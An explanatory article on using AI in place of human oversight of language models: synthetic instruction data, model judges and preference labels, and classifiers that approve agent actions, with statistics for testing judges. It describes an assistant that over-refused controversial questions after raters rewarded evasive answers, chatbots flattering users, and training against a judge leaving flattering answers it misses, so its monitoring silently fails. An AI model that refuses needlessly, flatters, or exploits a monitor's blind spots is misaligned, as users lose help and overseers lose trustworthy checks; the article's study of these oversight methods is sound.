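# Using AI in place of human oversight: synthetic training data, model-made labels and small-model filters

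## The human steps, and what can replace them

A large language model learns from a great deal of text to predict the next word, and people use it to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Learning to predict text isn't enough to make a model helpful, because text from the internet contains errors and abuse and seldom shows how to follow a request. Developers have therefore relied on people to demonstrate good answers and check the model's output. That work is slow and costly, and since 2022 developers have moved much of it to other models. An *AI proxy* is a model that does a step of supervision that a person used to do or would otherwise do. It may be a small, cheap model or a copy of the model it supervises.

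### Four places where people supervise a model

Most of the human work is visible in how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often didn't do what the user wanted. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well applicants spotted harmful outputs.

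The contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts. For the earliest version they also wrote some of the requests, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because ordering nine responses gives 36 pairs. The contractors also marked outputs that contained sexual or violent material, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. OpenAI used those marks to evaluate the model, not to block outputs, but a content filter has to make the same judgement. The team also filtered the training data to remove prompts that contained personal information.

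InstructGPT only produced text, so nobody had to approve its actions. People began approving models' actions when agents arrived, which are models that run commands, edit files or send data on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file.

| Human step | AI proxy | What a mistake does |
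|---|---|---|
| Writing example responses | A model that writes the requests, the responses or both | The new model learns the error as a correct answer |
| Comparing responses | A judge: a language model asked to score an output or to choose between two | Training rewards the worse kind of response wherever it occurs |
| Screening data or outputs | A small model that scores or classifies each item | Bad text enters the training set or reaches a user, or good text disappears |
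| Approving consequential actions | A classifier that allows or blocks each action | Files vanish or secrets leak, or harmless work stops |

Average quality is a useful measure of a model that writes training data, because one bad example among 13,000 usually does little harm. It is much less useful for a model that approves actions, because one wrongly approved deletion can be irreversible.

Proxies are attractive mostly because they are cheaper than people. Lambert estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model.

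### From examples to rewards

*Instruction data* are pairs of a request and a good response. In instruction tuning, a developer adjusts a model's parameters to make the good response more probable given the request. If a model wrote the requests, the responses or both, the data are *synthetic instruction data*. *Self-Instruct* (2022), which describes an early method for generating such data, observes that good examples are hard to come by because people need creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them.

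It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A *preference label* records that choice, whether a person or a judge made it. A *reward model* learns from many such labels to give any response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has reward *r*<sub>A</sub> and response B has reward *r*<sub>B</sub>, then

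$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the labels and looking for scores that make them probable. Each pair adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labelled winner. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. A mistaken label therefore shifts the scores more than a correct one does, and the shift is largest where the reward model already had the order right.

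*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage. A penalty also keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

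So even in RLHF, the model being trained learns directly from another model, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI*. They also replaced the people who supply the harmlessness labels. To do this, they wrote about ten principles and gave a language model two responses and one principle at a time. The model chose the less harmful response, and its choices became the preference labels. This method, *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), is the same as RLHF except that a model makes the preference labels. People still labelled helpfulness, and the reward model learned from both sets of labels, so the abstract's description of the principles as the only human oversight is true only of harmlessness.

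Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). It makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, relative to the starting model, and makes the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way.

DPO takes its labels on trust just as a reward model does, so swapping the training method does nothing to repair a bad judge.

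### Misses and false alarms

Screening and approval call for a yes or a no, and a check can go wrong in either direction. A false negative is a bad item that the check lets through, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of bad items that get through. A false positive is a good item that the check stops, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of good items that it stops. Imagine an agent that attempts 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful:

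| | Check stops it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The check misses 10 of the 50 bad actions, a false-negative rate of 20%, and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 good ones, a false-positive rate of 2%. Overall accuracy is not very informative when bad items are rare. The check reaches the right verdict on 971 of the 1,000 actions, but approving every action would be right on 950.

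An alarm is also more likely to be false when harmful actions are rarer. Here 19 of the 59 alarms, about a third, are false. If only 5 actions in 1,000 were harmful, a check with the same two rates would stop 4 of them along with about 20 harmless ones, so five alarms in six would be false. A person who has to investigate each alarm may well stop taking them seriously.

A developer can usually lower one rate by accepting a rise in the other. A *cascade* can ease this trade-off by arranging reviewers from cheap to costly, with each passing on the cases it should not settle. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the basic form, in which a small, fast model handles each input and a larger one takes over when the small model's result is not good enough. *Coverage* is the share of items that the automatic reviewers settle without passing them to a person. High coverage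 saves money, but it does not measure whether those items were settled correctly. The small model can also filter training data before the cascade is used, by discarding text to which it assigns a low probability. Xiao and Zhu treat such text as a poor match for what the small model has learned, which does not necessarily make it wrong or harmful.

### Why human labels are an imperfect standard

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which items are bad. In practice, developers check the proxy against a *human reference label*, which is the verdict of one rater, a majority of raters or an expert. *Agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, and human raters often disagree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had not gone through the screening test agreed 77.3%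 of the time.

Suppose that each rater, independently and on every pair, picks the better response with the same probability. If two raters agree on 72.6% of pairs, that probability is about 84%. A perfect proxy would then agree with a single rater on only about 84% of pairs, and the rater would be wrong on the rest. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so the 84% is only an illustration. Ouyang and colleagues also report that their reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. This is almost as well as one labeler predicts another, but it may still be some way below the highest accuracy possible.

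People also tire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects. It is still plausible that people block fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on.

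Labelers' expertise also varies. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, note that most labelers are crowdworkers or volunteers who know little about the research, so their idea of a good answer can differ from the researchers'. The InstructGPT contractors did not write most of the requests they judged, so they had to guess what a customer had meant. At one stage OpenAI asked them whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

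*Random errors* cancel out over many labels. If five raters are each right three times in four, and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time. *Systematic bias* skews labels the same way each time, so adding more labels of the same kind does not remove it, just as asking a judge that prefers longer answers five times does not remove that preference.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while model-made data have little noise but a lot of bias. That seems about right as a starting assumption, but human labels can also be biased. In Anthropic's work before *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Bai and colleagues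 turned to model-made labels partly to remove this human bias.

### From demonstrations to approvals

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and moved on to language tasks such as summarization. In March 2022, InstructGPT applied it to a broad range of written instructions, with people supplying both the demonstrations and the rankings. By December 2022, *Self-Instruct* was using a model to write the instructions. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), people wrote the first 175, the model generated new tasks from those, and a filter removed poor or repetitive ones. Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford dataset, used this method with answers from an OpenAI model. Model-made preference labels appeared at about the same time, in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) and UltraFeedback (2023), which Lambert calls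 the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. Google researchers then extended RLAIF beyond harmlessness to summarization and helpfulness, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Approvals were the last of these steps to change, in August 2026, when Anthropic made a classifier, instead of the user, the default reviewer of actions in new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans.

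AI has replaced people more fully in some steps than in others. According to Lambert, models now write most example responses better than people can at scale. Academic studies find that synthetic preference labels perform comparably to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. People still provide the benchmarks and correct answers that developers use to test everything else.

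For any of the four steps, a developer considering a proxy needs to know how often it errs, whether its errors lean one way, and whether anyone would notice. A sample of human reference labels gives a first estimate of the error rate, though with raters who disagree this much, 75% agreement could be very good or rather poor. The error rate also doesn't show whether the errors lean one way. A judge whose mistakes all favour confident-sounding answers can do quite different damage from one that makes just as many mistakes at random. Bai and colleagues themselves warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made. The risk of missing a bias is greatest when one judge both labels the training data and grades the finished model, because a model that has learned the judge's bias will then get a high mark for it.

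## Testing whether a model can stand in for human judges

A developer can test a model judge by giving it and several people the same items and comparing their verdicts. The comparison is easy to run, but its value depends mostly on decisions the developer makes beforehand.

### The rubric and the sample

The rubric is the written rule that raters apply. It should replace a vague question, such as "is this response bad?", with one that two strangers would answer alike. Writing such a question usually takes a trial run. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) ran two paid pilots before collecting labels for UPHELD, a set of human-written conversations in which people rate a model's proposed next turn. Their raters thought of a turn as either reasonable or not and struggled to rank two reasonable ones, so the final question was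 a yes or no.

The model judge normally gets the same rubric as the human judges, but may read it differently. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, measured how often chatbots flatter users, pose as human or otherwise encourage an unhealthy attachment. They revised their rubrics until the verdicts of their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, matched their own reading. That is a reasonable way to write a prompt, but the developer then needs to test the judge on new items, because the prompt has already been adjusted to fit the old ones.

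A random sample wastes most of the labelling when the important cases are rare. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, tested GPT-4 on a public collection of about 311,000 human verdicts on whether a document answers a search query. Only 1,031 were "highly relevant", so a random sample of 3,000 would have included about ten. The researchers instead drew 1,000 from each of the three relevance grades. A developer testing a safety judge can likewise oversample harmful outputs.

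How the developer finds the extra bad cases also matters. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark by having a small model discard most of 1.4 million English conversations before stronger models reviewed the rest. This method would be risky for measuring how often a judge misses bad items, because any that the small model misclassified as harmless would never reach the sample, and the judge may well miss the same ones. Adding some randomly chosen items and some cases from user complaints would reduce this risk.

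### Labelling without seeing the judge's verdict

At least two people should label every item without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Labels from a single rater can serve as a reference, but they don't show how much a second person would agree with them.

Tests of a model judge can overstate its agreement with humans if they see its scores before giving their own. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a transcribed flight over San Francisco Bay, and GPT-5.5 scored the replies from 1 to 5. One expert then re-scored 180 replies, a sample that deliberately included many poor ones, with GPT-5.5's scores shown next to the blank fields for the expert's own. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, so the correlation of 0.71 between the two sets of overall scores is probably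 too high, as Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge.

Even so, the expert scored the replies 0.79 points higher on average. The gap was 0.40 points for replies that the judge had scored 4 or 5, and 1.44 for those it had scored 1 or 2. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the judge is harsh on bad output, which is the safer error. Part of the larger gap for low-scoring replies may be a statistical effect, because those replies include some that the judge underrated by chance, and a second rater will tend to score them higher. The same effect should have lowered the expert's scores for the replies the judge rated highest, but the expert was more generous there too, so the overall difference is probably real. With only one expert, nobody can tell whether the judge was too strict or the expert too lenient.

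### Agreement beyond chance

The developer next measures how often the human raters agree with one another, and uses this as the standard for the model judge. Raw agreement, like overall accuracy, can mislead when bad items are rare. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a judge that always answers "safe" agrees with a perfect rater 95% of the time but misses every harmful output.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that chance alone would produce:

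$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual shares of "harmful" and "safe" verdicts but assigned them independently of each other. The always-safe judge answers "safe" 100% of the time and the rater 95%, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. The observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

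Kappa also depends on how common the bad items are. Take again the check on an agent's actions that misses 20% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| Share of items that are harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.78 |
| 5% | 97% | 0.72 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 0.27 |

Every row uses the same check, so a kappa from a sample with many added bad cases doesn't predict the kappa in real use. The false-negative and false-positive rates do carry over, as long as the bad and good items in the sample resemble the real ones. A developer should therefore report both rates alongside kappa.

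For graded scores, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Ghazanfari and colleagues obtained a weighted kappa of 0.60 and called the agreement "substantial". On the scale most researchers use, 0.60 is the border between "moderate" and "substantial", and these labels are arbitrary.

Huang and colleagues split six people into three pairs and had each pair label 30 responses. The two members of a pair agreed on 88.9% of responses (kappa 0.76), and the model judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). The judge seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, but 90 responses are too few to distinguish an equally good judge from one that is several points worse.

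Their second study used 180 new responses, 20 for each of the benchmark's nine rules, and found a wider gap. These are the overall figures and five of the rules:

| Rule against | Two people agree | Judge and a person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 95% | 97.5% |
| Claims to have emotions | 85% | 92.5% |
| Hooks that prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% |
| Deferring to a mistaken user | 80% | 70% |
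| Flattery | 90% | 70% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% |

The size of the flattery gap is uncertain because there were only 20 responses per rule. But two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did even worse on the same responses, at 65% each. This weakness is not visible in the pooled figure of 82.2%, and flattery is a fault that training on human approval can encourage.

Model judges also do worse on items that divide people. Five raters labelled each proposed turn in UPHELD, with a mean kappa of 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The judge's yes-or-no verdict matched the most common human answer 93% of the time when the raters were unanimous, 80% when three or four agreed, and 75.5% when only two did. Some of that drop comes from the labels, because the most common answer is less certain when raters are split. Still, a developer who tests only on unanimous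 items because their labels are cleaner will overestimate how well the judge does on the rest.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the judge catches all 60 harmful items in the sample. Its false-negative rate could still be about 5%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

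$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the *rule of three*. For 60 cases it gives 5%, and the exact formula gives 4.9%. A single miss among the 60 would raise the limit to almost 8%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 harmful cases without a miss, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Only harmful cases count towards *n*. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a random sample needs about 1,200 items to contain 60 harmful ones, which is the practical reason for adding harmful cases on purpose. The cases must also be independent, and 60 rewordings of one attack are closer to one case than to 60. A 5% limit on missed harmful cases may be fine for labelling preference data, but in a check that approves deletions, one harmful deletion in 20 could get through.

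### Is the judge better than one more rater?

Developers can't decide whether to replace human raters from a kappa of 0.7 alone, because there is no agreed pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead propose testing whether the model represents the group of raters better than one of its members does. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, but no answer key.

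The researcher first sets aside one rater, A. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining raters gave the same answer as the judge, and what share gave the same answer as A. Whichever has the higher share gets a point, and in a tie both do. Let ρ<sub>judge</sub> and ρ<sub>A</sub> be the shares of items on which each got a point. The judge beats A if a *t*-test supports

$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_A - \varepsilon$$

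where ε is an allowance for the fact that the model is cheaper. The researcher repeats this for every rater and corrects for having run several tests. The share of raters that the judge beats is its *winning rate*, and it passes with 0.5 or more.

The choice of ε can decide the result. For example, on 100 items, the judge and rater A might tie 75 times, with the judge doing better 15 times and A doing better 10 times. The judge then scores 0.90 and A scores 0.85. If ε is 0.1, the judge easily beats A (*t* = −3). If ε is 0, the judge's lead isn't statistically significant (*t* = −1), so it doesn't beat A.

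*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, set ε to 0, and its judge, made of several models, beat all three legal experts on 50 answers. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns removing knowledge from a model, set ε to 0.1 because the grading took little expertise. Its judge beat two of three graduate students on 120 questions, and would have failed the test if it had beaten only one.

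Calderon and colleagues found that nine of their ten datasets had at least one model that passed. They tried six models with four prompting techniques, so each dataset had up to 24 chances to produce a pass. A developer who tests one model with one prompt will probably fail more often.

A pass also doesn't show that the judge catches rare harms. If three perfect raters label 100 items, five of them harmful, a judge that labels everything safe ties with each rater on 95 items and loses on five, so it scores 0.95 against each rater's 1.00. With ε at 0.1, that counts as beating all three raters, and the judge passes despite missing every harmful item. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test for unbalanced labels, and adding harmful cases to the sample would also expose this judge. Neither helps if the raters share a mistake, because a judge that makes the same mistake will still seem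 to represent them well.

Another limitation is that each rater must label many items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, too few for the winning rate to be informative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes, using a statistic related to kappa that works for more than two raters. By default, the model passes if the data rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

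Omar and colleagues ran this test with 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 when each could use whichever prompt worked best. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Results also varied widely by task, with every model passing on a set of restaurant reviews and none passing on datasets about persuasion and loneliness. People agreed closely on the loneliness labels (0.90), so a task that is clear to people can still be hard for a model. Models that passed usually needed only about 100 items.

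One of the image datasets came with correct answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single task that people found easy, with an average accuracy of 94%.

The test is much less informative when people barely agree, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

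### Harm labels and preferences on video

A model can agree with human judges on one question and disagree with them on another about the same items. In *SAFESORA*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected human labels for about 57,000 generated videos and compared some of them with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o saw only still frames, at most ten at a time. It agreed well with crowdworkers about which videos were harmful but poorly about which of two videos was better. Showing it more frames moved its agreement on preferences closer to chance. Dai and colleagues suggest that a single frame is enough for most harm labels, whereas some preferences depend on how a video develops over time. They concluded that it was too early to replace people.

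It is still unclear whether newer judges that accept video directly would do better than GPT-4o did on SafeSora. Omar and colleagues used only one video dataset, a different one that also consists of preferences. Agreement among people was only 0.04, and replacing a person's label with a Gemini model's raised it to 0.08 at best. The low agreement suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the question, because a judge can't match a shared preference that people don't have.

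### When to repeat the test

A new judge model needs its own test, even if it does better than the old one on other benchmarks. On the second set of EUDAIMONIA responses, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 71.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also flagged 79.3% of responses for hooks that prolong the conversation, compared with 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The judges still ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between any two judges. Changing the judge may therefore matter little when a developer only wants to know which model is better, but it can seriously disrupt a system that blocks outputs or sets a maximum rate of violations.

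Small changes to the prompt also affect how closely a model matches human judges. When Thomas and colleagues added a line telling GPT-4 that it was a search quality rater, kappa fell from 0.38 to 0.32. Paraphrasing the prompt also changed GPT-4's accuracy unpredictably. In UPHELD, asking the judge to explain its yes-or-no answer lowered its correlation with human ratings of content from 0.40 to 0.23.

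New kinds of input include new languages. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare the helpfulness of answers from models with and without safety training, in English and five other languages. They found that safety training generally reduced helpfulness more for non-English users. A judge that is less reliable in Thai than in English would push the Thai results towards an even split, which could create such a difference or hide one. The researchers therefore also compared the judge with human judgement.

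The test results also go out of date when a developer trains a model against the judge. Suppose the judge misses 5 in 100 bad answers, all of them flattering. Training penalises the other 95 but doesn't penalise the flattering ones and may even reward them, so most of the bad answers that remain are ones the judge misses. Its false-negative rate can rise from 5% to nearly 100% even though the judge hasn't changed.

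A developer can test a new judge or prompt with little extra work by reusing the human labels, but the test gradually becomes less fair if the developer keeps using the same labels to choose between prompts. New inputs or a newly trained model require fresh labels, which can also help correct the judge's estimates.

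## Generating instruction data instead of collecting it from people

Synthetic instruction data are harder to check item by item than a judge's verdicts, because most requests have many good responses rather than a single human answer to compare against. Researchers therefore train a model on the data and measure how well it performs. The model that writes the responses is called the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is called the *student*. Training a student on a teacher's output is a form of *distillation*.

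### From seed requests to a trained student

A typical pipeline has six steps, and models have taken over more of the work in some than in others:

| Step | What people did | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting seed requests | Wrote every request or gathered them from users | A small human-written set, web pages or nothing at all |
| Writing new requests | Thought of each task | A model that imitates or varies the seeds |
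| Writing responses | Wrote a demonstration for each request | A teacher model |
| Removing duplicates | Noticed repeats while reading | Software that measures how similar two texts are |
| Filtering for quality | Reviewed the examples and dropped bad ones | A judge that scores each example |
| Training | Chose the data and decided when to stop | Still mostly people, who may rely on a judge's scores |

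A pipeline's *seeds* are the requests it starts from. Alpaca grew from the 175 seeds of *Self-Instruct* to 52,000 examples. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from LIMA, a set of 1,000 requests with responses that people wrote themselves or selected from online forums for quality and variety.

*Self-Instruct* gets new requests by showing a model a few existing tasks and asking for more. Mehri and colleagues gave the model more guidance. They had GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, describe what was good about each seed request, which subjects it covered and which skills it required. The model then wrote ten new requests on those subjects and another ten that needed those skills.

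GPT-4o mini was also the teacher. It drafted a response to each new request, then revised the draft using comments it had made on the human response to the original seed. Mehri and colleagues call this *reference-level feedback*. Commenting on each draft separately, the more common method, would have taken 11,000 sets of comments instead of 1,000. A comment on the seed's response doesn't always fit the new one, so the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant comments.

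The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 10,000 examples of this kind, which cost less than $20 to make. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares each response with a fixed baseline model's. The trained model's win rate, corrected for length, rose from 22.9% to 44.0%. Using separate comments on each draft instead raised it to 42.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Reference-level feedback had a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder requests (35.9% against 30.8%). Training on the 1,000 LIMA seed examples alone, without any synthetic data, raised the AlpacaEval score to 32.5%, which is nearly half of the full gain.

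Models tend to repeat themselves, so developers remove near-duplicates before training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, used a fast method called MinHash to estimate how many short word sequences two requests have in common, and dropped requests that overlapped too much. This step takes little compute, and skipping it lowered the student's average score slightly, from 28.4 to 27.6 on instruction-following benchmarks and from 52.4 to 51.9 on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

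Filtering for quality doesn't necessarily improve the student model. Mehri and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare its own drafts with its revisions, and kept only the examples where the revision won, about half of the total. Training on 4,000 of these gave a win rate of 42.6%, just below the 44.0% from the full 10,000. The filter reduced the amount of training, but some of the discarded examples were probably still useful. GPT-4o mini was also judging its own output, and a model may well miss a mistake that it has just made.

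Choosing which version of the model to keep is one of the few decisions people make during training, and Mehri and colleagues automated that too. They trained for 15 passes over the data and picked the version with the best win rate on 100 requests that a larger model, GPT-4o, had written. After the seeds, people wrote only the prompts and graded nothing.

### Where the requests come from

Requests that a model writes from seeds tend to resemble the seeds. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses no seeds. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. Magpie gives a chat model only that marker, and the model continues with a plausible user request and then answers it. The pipeline is very simple, but it can only produce the kinds of requests that the model has learned to predict from users.

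Web pages bring in subjects that the model might not generate by itself. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, used them to build SynthQuestions, a set of a million requests. They collected 1.92 million conversations from existing datasets and reduced them to 690,000 by cleaning and deduplicating. A judge scored each opening request on seven criteria, such as whether it was specific and whether it involved solving a problem, and 29,000 got full marks. For each of these, the researchers searched the web for a related page and had a model invent a user and a motive connecting the page to the request.

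These 29,000 cases served as worked examples. Given a new page, a smaller model made up a user and a motive and wrote what that user would ask. For example, from an article about diagnosing thyroid nodules, it made up a medical researcher who wanted to design a better test and wrote a detailed question about how to do so.

Zhu and colleagues also had a model imitate the human requests directly, without the page, the user or the motive. The student's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 58.3% to about 45%, even though a larger model wrote the requests. Part of the drop came from losing the full pipeline's pages about maths and code. But removing only those pages lowered accuracy to 50.3%, so starting from a page and an imagined user probably helped too.

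Jiang and colleagues turn web pages into training examples in two ways. In the first, the request consists of the page and an instruction to rewrite it or extract something from it. In the second, a model guesses what question the page would answer, drafts a response and then corrects it with information from the page. The first method improved reasoning more, the second improved question answering more, and mixing their examples two to one worked best. Making 100,000 examples with GPT-4o mini cost $38.57.

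They compared this method, WebR, with two other sources of requests. Each source supplied 100,000 requests, GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses, and the student was always Llama-3-8B. The "older datasets" in the table are a mixture, in which people wrote some of the requests and models wrote others:

| Source of requests | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets, partly human-written | 30.4% | 28.0% | 43.3% |
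| Magpie | 32.6% | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Web pages (WebR) | 34.4% | 31.1% | 43.8% |
| Half older datasets, half WebR | 35.0% | 34.2% | 48.1% |

Magpie did slightly better than the partly human mixture on AlpacaEval 2, but 6.5 points worse on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response meets explicit requirements, such as a word limit, so a judge's preferences can't affect the result. WebR beat both, though Jiang and colleagues were testing their own method. The blend in the last row did even better with the same number of examples, which suggests that combining requests from two sources can work better than taking the same number from the better source alone.

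### Human-written against model-written requests

Because models wrote some of the requests in that mixture, the comparison can't show how much people contribute. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations between people and 25 chatbots. They excluded conversations flagged as toxic and took the opening request from each of the remaining 732,392. Removing duplicates, about 38% of these requests, left roughly 453,000.

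They threw away the chatbots' responses and had two open models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT, write new ones. The creators of Magpie had already published datasets in which the same two models wrote both the requests and the responses. By cutting their own datasets to the same size, Ma and colleagues could compare students whose training data differed mainly in who had written the requests. The student was Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 graded its answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations:

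| Teacher | Number of examples | Human-written requests | Magpie requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Human-written requests led by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Scores varied by only about 0.1 when the same student model answered the questions again, though repeating the training could shift them more.

Ma and colleagues used a judge to pick the highest-scoring examples for the human-written sets, and the 49,052 were the top ninth of their collection. They borrowed this filter from Magpie, but such strict selection could still explain some of the lead. The lead was just as large with 200,000 examples, almost half of the collection, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

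The responses mattered much more than the requests. When Ma and colleagues trained the student on the chatbots' original responses, it scored 4.15, even though a judge had picked the best response wherever there were several. With new responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, it scored 6.82. That gain of 2.7 points was roughly four times the gain from using human-written requests. People now seem to be more useful for writing requests than for writing responses.

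It is less clear why human requests work better. Jiang and colleagues had a model rate requests from several datasets for quality and difficulty, and the synthetic ones generally scored higher than the human ones. A model's rating of a request may therefore be a poor guide to how much a student model will learn from it. Human requests might help because they are vague, oddly phrased or about things that synthetic requests would miss, but neither study tested this.

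The advantage also didn't hold for every student model. Ma and colleagues compared their full datasets with the strongest Magpie set on four students, and three did better with human-written requests. The exception was the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which scored 6.49 with human-written requests and 6.85 with Magpie's. The human-written requests gave it a higher score on the first turn of each conversation (7.50 against 7.16) but a much lower one on the second (5.39 against 6.50). Ma and colleagues point out that this Magpie set contains longer conversations, while theirs has only single exchanges. This probably explains part of the gap, but the other three students were trained on the same single exchanges and still scored higher on the second turn than they did with Magpie.

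Large logs of human requests exist mainly in English. To test whether the method worked in another language, Ma and colleagues machine-translated the requests into Japanese and had the same two teachers answer them. Four of the five students trained on Gemma's responses did better than the versions their own developers had tuned. The training taught the students to follow Japanese requests and helped with writing, role-play and science.

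Synthetic instruction data helped much less with questions that depended on Japanese history, finance or manners. Further training on ordinary Japanese text before the instruction tuning did improve those answers. Using requests translated from English may have added to the weakness, because people who write to a chatbot in English probably rarely ask about Japanese manners. Developers can't count on synthetic instruction data to teach a model about a culture.

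All of these scores come from model graders, not people, and GPT-4 produced the main English results. Both students in a pair learned the same teacher model's style, so a grader biased towards that style should favour them about equally. But GPT-4 could still rate one student higher for reasons that people wouldn't share, and 80 conversations can't cover much of what users ask for.

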